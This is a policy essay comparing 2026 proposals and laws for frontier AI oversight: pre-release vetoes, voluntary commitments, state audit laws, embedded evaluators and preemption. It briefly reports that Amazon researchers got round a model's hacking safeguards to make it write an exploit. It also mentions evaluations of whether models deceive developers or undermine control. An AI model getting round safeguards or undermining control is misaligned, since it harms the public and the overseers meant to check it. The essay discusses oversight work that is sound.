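Google bases FARO on FINRA, a private body that supervises brokerage firms, is funded by them and is overseen by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. FARO's board would mix independent directors with industry representatives, and a federal agency would have an "ultimate veto". Google describes this as supervision of the organisation, and the agency would not vote on each model. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, a company would attest to FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework. Auditors would at first check only whether the company had followed its own procedures, and their reports would stay confidential.

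Hassabis wants the standards body to test the models itself. Labs would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. Hassabis, a Google executive, was thus proposing a veto over releases a month after Google had proposed an attestation. He told Axios that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)).

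Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's essay, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". They can easily agree on a voluntary first stage because it binds nobody. Their agreement would mean more if it covered who judges whether the tests are good enough to become compulsory.

Zuckerberg rejects government review before release. He proposes instead that labs lend the government engineers and give it "intermediate training checkpoints", which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Officials could then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems before the public can use it. Zuckerberg accepts that he should not be the only person deciding on Meta's releases, so Meta's independent directors will approve its safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. But he also describes Meta as "a founder-controlled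 company", and directors whom he can remove are a weak check on him.

### Thirty days before launch

Suppose a company intends to launch a model on 31 March. On 1 March, its staff discover that the model can guide someone with ordinary laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. They add a filter that blocks nearly all such requests. The managers decide that the remaining risk is small enough to launch on time, but some staff disagree. The model was trained with 3×10^26 FLOP and the company earns several billion dollars a year, so all the plans apply.

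Anthropic's plan would have required the company to test for biological weapons anyway, since that is one of the four risks it covers. If an outside evaluator examined the model in March and found a significant risk despite the filter, the agency could order the company not to release it or, in the more cautious version of the plan, ask a court to do so. If the company disagreed, it could get a fast hearing before a judge. If the evaluator sided with the managers, the agency would have to accept the launch, because one of Anthropic's safeguards prevents the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The staff who disagreed could report their concerns to the agency without fear of retaliation, but their report alone would not be grounds for a ban.

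Read literally, though, Anthropic's plan might let the company launch on 31 March before any outsider had looked at the new ability. The plan would require companies to engage an evaluator "regularly", but the evaluator would review the company's latest risk report, which may be months old, and the report on a new model is due only when the company releases it. The clause on dangerous models refers to models "as deployed", and the main remedy is a ban on "further" models. Amodei's essay suggests that he wants the evaluation to come before release, and Congress could fix the problem by adding a sentence that requires this.

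Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would evaluate the model before launch, so the government would learn about the virus problem in March at the latest. CAISI might recommend a better filter or a month's delay. The company could refuse, launch on 31 March and publish its reasons. Refusing would be risky, because customers would read the findings, and if somebody later used the model to make a virus, the victims' lawyers could show a jury the government's written warning. But if CAISI were still testing when its deadline passed, the company could launch without having received a warning.

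The outcome under Google's plan would, for now, depend on the company's own safety framework. The company could truthfully attest that it had followed its rules if the framework was vague, but not if it required a stronger filter for a model with this ability. Google also wants companies to give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in sensitive areas of national security. Officials might therefore find the problem themselves, but Google does not describe any power to stop the launch. In Hassabis's first stage the result would be much the same, although the standards body would have its own test results. In his second stage the model would have to pass, or the company would lose the American market. Hassabis doesn't say where the company could appeal.

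Under Meta's plan, the government might have had a partly trained copy of the model since January, and could have spotted the ability before the company did. That would be the earliest warning under any of the plans, though a partly trained model may not yet show what the finished one can do. Nobody outside the company could stop the launch. If the company were Meta, its directors would review whether the model met their criteria.

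Early access also helps much less with a virus than with a cyberattack, because two months is long enough to repair some computer systems but not to vaccinate a country. Zuckerberg addresses part of this difficulty by calling for tighter control of dangerous biological materials and faster approval of treatments. He argues that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He says Meta should change its approach if harmful cases begin to appear, but the first such case could be an epidemic.

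Suppose the company releases the model, and a week later users find a way around the filter. The agency Anthropic proposes could, in an extreme case, seek to restrict access to the model. Hassabis would have the company work with the standards body to fix the problem. OpenAI would require the company to report a serious incident but let it decide whether to withdraw the model. If the company had published the model's weights, none of these measures would get the model back.

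That June, President Trump set up a system for the US government to review models. It selects models for early government access based on their hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

### An order that did not authorise licensing

Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026, after calling off the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Under the order, the head of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered" (Federal Register, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according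 to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order is voluntary, and under one clause, nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. The clause gives companies only limited protection, because officials can still use powers they already have under other laws.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against hacking. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026)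 cites a source who said officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models, although it had already tested them with the government.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) gave a different reason for the order, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. David Sacks, Trump's former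 AI adviser, accused Anthropic of releasing Fable recklessly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

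Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked a company to limit a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Miami Herald reported that Altman told staff the government would be approving access "customer by customer". CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI announced a general release in early July.

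Nobody seems to have been officially responsible for deciding whether to release the model. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

### How the companies reacted

Both companies complied and both objected, but they asked for different things. Anthropic had just proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models, and it kept that proposal after the government blocked an Anthropic model. It argued that this power needs a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order met none of these conditions. It also warned that new releases would nearly stop if every company had to recall a model over a narrow flaw in its safeguards. After the controls ended, it asked for strong rules that apply equally to every frontier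 developer.

OpenAI wanted less government control over access. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from users and from people defending computer systems. Two weeks later Altman called it "a very productive process". Both statements may have been sincere, since a company can dislike a delay and still find the testers useful. But Altman also had good reason to be polite to officials who had recently forced a competitor's best product off the market.

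Sacks called Anthropic's release reckless, but warned two weeks later that restricting access to America's best models would undercut Trump's strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Pielemeier and colleagues noted that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has criticised the current arrangements as "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member, said the voluntary order was in practice a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, not even the officials who ran it. A note in the essay says it does not represent OpenAI's views. Officials who have no standard for approving a release will find it safer to refuse. The essay also accepted that the government was right to worry about the risks.

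### Can a government be trusted with a veto?

Over the summer, opponents of a veto gained good evidence that officials could misuse one. The administration was already feuding with Anthropic when it issued the order. It gave Anthropic a few hours and no written reasons, while it made a request to OpenAI and negotiated. Some of the difference may be innocent, because Anthropic's model was already public and OpenAI's was not. A large part of the problem is that outsiders can't tell.

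But the same events weaken the case against a statutory veto. Congress had given nobody the power to approve models, and the government used export controls to stop one anyway. As long as officials are willing to do this, companies face a veto with or without a statute, and a statute would set rules for it.

Anthropic proposes three protections for developers. The agency could act only on the four listed violations, it would have to treat equally capable models alike, and a developer could challenge its decisions before a judge. In the most cautious version, the agency would have to win in court before acting against a developer, except for temporary measures against an imminent catastrophe. These rules would have made the June order difficult to defend, since no listed violation was apparent to outsiders. However, they would bind only the new agency, not the officials who control exports.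 Unless Congress also limited those officials' existing powers, they could still block a model that had passed every test.

OpenAI's protection against misuse is simpler, because its agency could only give advice and would have no veto to abuse. Google and Hassabis would put an industry body between politicians and companies. That might make political favouritism less likely, but it could introduce another kind of favouritism, because companies on the board would help set the tests their rivals must pass. Hassabis would add independent experts and representatives of open-source developers to the board.

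### Delay and expertise

Zuckerberg objects to review mainly because it takes time. He argues that delaying American models "even by a month" could let foreign ones race ahead, and that a two-month lead is extremely valuable. A fixed 30-day review would slow companies down less than this suggests. If they keep training new models during the review, each release comes a month later than it otherwise would, but the delay doesn't grow from one model to the next. Much of the review can also overlap with testing the company would do anyway. For example, OpenAI spent several weeks attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards before its preview.

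Unpredictable delays are worse than predictable ones. A hospital can plan for a model that arrives a month late more easily than for one that disappears without notice. In August, the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warned that customers might avoid building important systems on American models, and that allies might doubt whether the models would be available when needed.

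OpenAI's deadline would deal with this, but if a missed deadline means automatic permission, anyone who wants less scrutiny can get it by keeping CAISI short of money. Axios reported that CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million, and that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out its part of Trump's AI plan. A developer could also answer CAISI's questions slowly until the deadline passes. Congress could reduce the problem by pausing the review period while a developer owes information, or by requiring the developer to ask a court for permission when CAISI is late.

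The government lacks more than money. Hyperdimensional's essay recounts that officials dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, although he had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Fable case, officials also had no agreed way to judge whether Amazon's discovery was serious. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such discoveries on how much they add to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they require, and how easily other people could find them. Amazon's method would score low on the first measure if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, though it reports that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

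Each company proposes a way to address the shortage of experts. OpenAI wants CAISI to be able to hire quickly, pay competitive salaries and use classified computers. Anthropic would rely on outside evaluators, though a government agency might take over the work later. Google argues that an industry-funded FARO could pay market rates and get security clearances for its staff.

Google is probably right that its proposed standards body, FARO, would find it easiest to hire experts. But those experts would often come from the handful of companies that provide most of its funding, and hope to go back. FINRA, by contrast, supervises more than 3,000 brokerage firms, so no single firm matters much to its budget. FINRA also spends much of its time checking whether brokers have followed fairly settled rules, while FARO would have to decide whether a new kind of model is too dangerous to sell, when its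 funders have billions of dollars at stake.

### Advice that a company can ignore

The first argument for a veto is that the developer has a conflict of interest. A company that has spent billions on a model wants to sell it, and a launch date can matter a great deal to investors. For example, OpenAI confidentially filed on 8 June to sell shares to the public, less than three weeks before the government asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. The managers in the virus example could be swayed by such pressures even if they are honest.

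The White House only asked OpenAI to limit its release, and OpenAI did. OpenAI might reply that this shows companies do take advice, but it is weak evidence that they would follow CAISI's recommendations if the law said that nobody could enforce them. OpenAI had watched the government take down Anthropic's models two weeks earlier, so the request carried an obvious threat.

An agency with a veto will also make mistakes, even if its testers are good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies release 20 frontier models a year and that one of them is dangerous, with a 5% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The agency's tests catch a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly fail a safe one 10% of the time. On average it would block 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about 70% of its vetoes would be wrong. The vetoes would avert an expected loss of $4 billion a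 year, so they would be worth having if each wrongly blocked model cost companies and customers less than about $2.1 billion.

If the agency's findings were only advisory, and developers followed half of them regardless of whether they were right, the benefit of correct findings and the harm from mistaken ones would both fall by half. So if the veto was worth having, the advice would be worth half as much. It would be worth more than that if developers could tell which warnings were mistaken. Perhaps they can, but they lose money whenever they accept a warning, so they will be tempted to see mistakes where there are none.

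Meta makes a different objection, which would apply even if the agency never made a mistake. Zuckerberg worries most about concentration, so he thinks the most dangerous outcome is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. A ban on release leaves the model inside the company, where staff can keep using it. That is a good reason to inspect internal use too, and Anthropic and OpenAI both propose some outside scrutiny of it. It is a weaker reason to release the model, because Zuckerberg's argument that widely shared tools help defenders as well as attackers applies much better to hacking than to biological viruses.

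OpenAI may since have moved closer to supporting a veto. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the company requested rules that would include "pre-deployment evaluation gates". If a gate only requires the company to complete an evaluation, the proposal is the same as the June plan, but if the model has to pass, OpenAI is again asking for something close to the licence Altman described to the Senate in 2023.

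## Voluntary commitments and compulsory outside audits

Most of the release plans that companies published in 2026 leave the final decision with the developer, at least at first, so it matters whether anyone checks what the developer reports. Company statements often merge the question of whether a safety practice is a promise or a legal duty with the question of whether the company or an outsider checks the work. A company can welcome outside checks and still oppose every law that would require them. A law can also require a safety plan without having anyone check whether the company follows it. The table gives an example of each combination.

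| | The company checks itself | An outsider checks |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | Safety frameworks pledged at Seoul in 2024 | Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI since autumn 2026 |
| Required | California's SB 53 | Illinois's SB 315 |

### Promises from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden White House that their own staff and outside experts would test new models before release, and that they would protect unreleased weights against theft. Other companies joined later. There was no penalty for breaking these promises, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

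The next set of commitments was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR counts four more that joined afterwards. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, but the AI Act binds every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU. The Code is one way to show compliance with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign must prove its compliance some other way. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. As METR quotes it, this chapter requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk,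 including at least one that their model has not reached. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, still feared that the Act and the Code would slow AI in Europe, especially if they departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules "over-reach". Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

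Kaplan's complaint about scope had some merit, because the Act itself does not require outside evaluation. But xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter was not every critic's main objection. Much of the dispute was about copyright, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

### How well companies kept their promises

The best evidence on the 2023 commitments comes from Jennifer Wang and colleagues, who scored sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The researchers could score only what companies had made public, so a company that had excellent security but did not disclose it would have scored badly, and outsiders could not have distinguished it from one that had done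 nothing.

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it required companies to publish a framework. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR found frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies. Only nine of the twelve described conditions for holding back a deployment, which was a central part of what they had promised.

Companies have also rewritten promises. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time it had a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude 4 Opus with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that by then Anthropic's policy no longer contained the detailed warning-sign tests for the fourth level that the original promise had included. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had superseded the 2023 policy, and that the current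 policy set capability thresholds for the fourth level. A marked-up document on its website discussed the change.

Anthropic made the promise and also decided when it was out of date. Dropping the promise doesn't show that the release was dangerous, and the new policy may have been better than the old one. Two months later, Anthropic said it would sign the EU Code, which requires companies to define a tier of risk before their models reach it. This requirement is quite close to the promise Anthropic had dropped, but an outside authority could enforce it.

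AI companies have still given outsiders access that no law required. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose.

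### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI models had broken into other organisations' computers, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The Accord has four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
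2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

Five chief executives signed: Amodei for Anthropic, Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Zuckerberg for Meta. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also signed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times. Both companies had made the 2023 commitments.

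The Accord has no legal force. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. But the signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that they named no common auditor or testing method.

The third layer is also narrower than it sounds, because the company decides what its controls are meant to do. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the wording, under which the outsider assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company has installed a weak filter against requests for help with weapons, an honest auditor could report that it is working as designed.

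### Why not leave it voluntary?

Companies can make promises faster than Congress can pass laws. The Accord came about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require outside audits, was introduced on 23 July and was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Companies can also revise their controls as models change, and they know their own systems better than any official does.

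The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that under the Accord a lab can choose a knowledgeable auditor without waiting for the government to license one. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that a company tends to do the minimum when it commissions an assessment only because the law demands it. The assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes, he said.

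This is a drawback of compulsory audits, but voluntary assessments can be empty too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on two new laws about AI auditors, told the same outlet that companies may test models as a performance to reassure the public. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. O'Shaughnessy's argument works best for companies that already want to find their own faults, which are the companies that least need a law.

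Cato likes the Accord but lists several gaps in it. A new lab that never signed has no obligations, nobody has defined "robust" controls, and the Accord states no sanctions. Cato suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might punish a company that broke its public promises. That would give the Accord some force, but it would also encourage companies to make vague promises, because specific ones are easier to break. The Commission also might not be able to punish a company that openly withdrew a promise, since doing so would presumably not be deceptive.

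Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, said that SB 315 matched what the leading companies were already doing voluntarily, according to an article that SoylentNews reposted. He still valued the law as a "baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". If he is right, the law would add little burden for the careful companies and do little to improve their practices. It would mainly affect companies that would otherwise stop testing or never start.

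### What an auditor can check

Enforcing a law that requires a safety plan depends on knowing whether the company follows the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to find out and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Jackson's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (2025) reports that the experts Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 had stressed the value of compulsory outside evaluation, but SB 53 left outside evaluation optional.

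Outsiders can do two different jobs, one of which is to check whether a company followed its own framework. Suppose the framework says that staff will test every new model for help with biological weapons and that two senior managers will approve the results before launch. A compliance auditor asks for the test records and the two signatures. This is similar to ordinary auditing, and two competent auditors should usually reach the same answer. But the company would pass even if the test consisted of ten easy questions.

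To assess how dangerous a model is, an evaluator has to try to get its help with a weapon, examine its safeguards and judge how much risk remains. That is the more important question, but the answer is much less reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, said in WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from test results about settings other than those in which the model was tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluation becomes less accurate as systems become more complex. "It's a mess," she said of tests on several AI agents working together, the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face.

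### Massachusetts against Illinois

Illinois chose an easier kind of audit, a yearly check of compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill, while Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, opposed it. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, complained that companies would have to open sensitive systems to "untested auditors". In Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. The law's revenue threshold exempts nearly all of those firms.

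In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill with a section on frontier AI. The section, detailed in an amendment, Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would require a large developer to commission a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The developer would also have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, and hire outsiders to evaluate its models within 30 days of each report and at least once every 120 days.

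The evaluators would assess every type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research. They would have access to the company's most capable models, including any it had not released, and would say whether they disagreed with the company's report. They would then publish their findings, with limited redactions. The state could not use the findings to halt development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

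Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The company had less to change than some rivals, because it already published risk reports and METR had reviewed several of them.

OpenAI wrote to legislators in August asking them to copy Illinois, and warned that "fragmented oversight" would be an "unhappy result", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. It also argued that frequent reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

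Comparing the Illinois audit to a car inspection overstates what the audit covers, because the auditor does not have to test the model. The audit is closer to a check that the developer has followed its own procedures.

The argument about delay is also weak, because nothing in the amendment makes a release wait for an evaluation. Suppose the evaluators finish on 1 March and the company launches a new model on 5 March. Unless the company publishes another risk report sooner, the next evaluation is not due until 29 June, so the model could be on sale for almost four months before the evaluators examined it. Although evaluations would take up staff time and cautious lawyers might advise waiting for the results, people worried about dangerous releases have more reason to object to this timetable than OpenAI does.

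Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, so both the results and compliance would be uncertain, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Mallen and Reuel's comments support the point about results. The timetable also supports Google's objection, because evaluations could begin on 1 January 2027, while the attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to produce a plan that included standards for evaluators. The worry about compliance is less convincing, because the amendment does not require any model to pass an evaluation. A company would comply by hiring qualified evaluators, giving them access and publishing what the amendment requires. Google also promised to use an outside auditor when it signed the Accord a few weeks later, although the standards were no more settled then. Unlike under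 the amendment, it could not be fined for breaking that promise.

The dispute was still unresolved in early December. The Massachusetts House had passed its own version of the economic development bill by 148 votes to 2, without any rules on frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. If they don't agree on a text and pass it in both chambers by 5 January 2027, the bill lapses, so the AI section could fail for reasons unrelated to AI. One of the lead House negotiators said that month that they might not finish all twelve of the bills in such talks, though his Senate counterpart was optimistic. Lisinski (2026), in *Amid legislative freeze, annual spending bill is already one of the latest*, found the same uncertainty about the legislature's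 unfinished work in general.

### OpenAI backs a federal audit

In September, a few weeks after its letters to Massachusetts, OpenAI endorsed the audit clause of the FRONTIER Act but not the rest of the bill. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, announced the endorsement at a meeting with members of Congress, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

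The clause would require an independent organisation to decide whether a company's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This goes well beyond the Illinois requirement, which a company can meet with a poor plan as long as it follows it. The federal auditor would have to judge the plan itself, which seems to require some view of how dangerous the models are. OpenAI was therefore supporting much of what it had opposed in Massachusetts, this time at the federal level.

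OpenAI's explanation is that it wants independent assessments handled federally, which is consistent with its 2024 letter on SB 1047. A single national evaluation would also cost less than several state ones. But supporting a clause in a bill that has not had a hearing commits a company to very little, while the Massachusetts rules could have applied within months. OpenAI may have wanted both to avoid duplicate assessments and to avoid rules that would soon bind it. A company that mainly feared duplication could have asked Massachusetts to pass its rules and let them expire once a federal audit began.

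### Evaluators inside the labs

While legislators debated, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their companies. Amodei made Anthropic's pledge in his September essay on pacing. Sam Altman made OpenAI's on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can also examine how it trained the model, what its monitoring systems have caught and what staff worry about, whereas an ordinary tester who receives a finished model for two weeks learns only how it behaves in that time. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish all of its safety evidence, because some would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. It would instead show the evidence to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions.

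In October, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, starting with six people from METR. They have company computers and office space, but no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

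Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. The Massachusetts amendment, which Anthropic supports, would require evaluators to publish their reports, so this arrangement apparently would not satisfy it. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

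On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, sent six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to control them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). METR is examining the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

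Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Each group sees what OpenAI agrees its study needs. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers will at least know where the gaps are. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase, so Altman may still keep his promise in full.

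Staff also need to feel free to talk to the evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If so, even an evaluator who works in the company's offices could miss what the staff know.

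### Who pays, and who opens the door

Most evaluators depend on the companies they judge. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. The Massachusetts amendment would direct the attorney general to provide or arrange such funding if the legislature paid for it. Until then, developers could pay evaluators at market rates, as long as the fee did not depend on the findings.

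A common fund would solve only part of the problem. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but METR relies on companies for access to their models and for free use of them. A company that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back. The Massachusetts amendment would guarantee evaluators access, but each company would still choose which evaluator to hire. Removing that pressure would require someone else to choose the evaluator, and none of the 2026 audit laws or promises provides for that.

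California has started by regulating auditors. Two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September require them to register with the state and meet rules on independence, and allow them to apply for state credentials. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, though an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise on whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the companies that build the most powerful models.

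## State laws and a single national standard

OpenAI's wish to have outside assessments handled nationally is part of a wider argument that technology companies and their trade groups make against a "patchwork" of state laws:

1. A frontier model is a national product. The developer trains it once and sells the same model in every state.
2. State laws differ, and some of them conflict.
3. Compliance costs grow with every state that passes a law, and the extra spending makes nobody safer.
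4. Congress should therefore set one rule and override state rules on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption.

In November 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

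The debate over a single national standard covers state AI laws of every kind, not only those on frontier models. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CSIS compared six state bills on frontier models, including the vetoed SB 1047.

### Where the three state laws differ

Two laws conflict in the strict sense if a company can't obey both. At a panel on 1 December, CCIA president Matt Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that make companies verify their users' ages while restricting the personal information companies could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

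The main duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 don't create that kind of problem:

| Duty | Difference between the laws | What would satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Illinois starts in January 2028 | One document |
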